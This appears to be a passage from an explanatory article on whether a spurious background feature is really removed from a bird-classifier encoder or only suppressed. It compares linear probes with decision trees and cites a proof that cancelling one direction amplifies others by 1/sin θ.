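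That recovery depended on keeping the encoder frozen. When the encoder could also learn, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear classifier could barely detect B in the four numbers (0.511). Decision trees, which can use nonlinear patterns, still reached 0.72, but their score fell when the researchers added a little noise. Failing to detect information with a linear test is therefore weak evidence that the information was deleted.

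Samanta and colleagues also prove that any linear operation that removes one direction completely and leaves another intact must amplify some signals by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between the two directions. This equals 1/sin θ, the factor by which cancelling a shortcut lengthens the last layer's weights. Rotating to new coordinates doesn't avoid the amplification, because the angle between the bird and background directions stays the same.

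Suppressing the shortcut may be enough for a bird classifier whose last layer stays fixed. But a new last layer fitted to biased data could still use the shortcut, because suppression doesn't remove it. Neither Ahsan and colleagues nor Darbinyan and colleagues report whether a new classifier could still detect the shortcut from the cleaned coordinates, which would be easy to test.

Removing the background from the encoder probably requires training the encoder. In Samanta and colleagues' network, which they tested only on artificial inputs, training the other fifteen outputs was enough to shrink B's contribution to about a hundredth of its size, because B was unrelated to those outputs and only disturbed their predictions. A background that matches the label in 95% of pictures helps predictions more often than it disturbs them, so training would presumably shrink its contribution only if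 the data were balanced.
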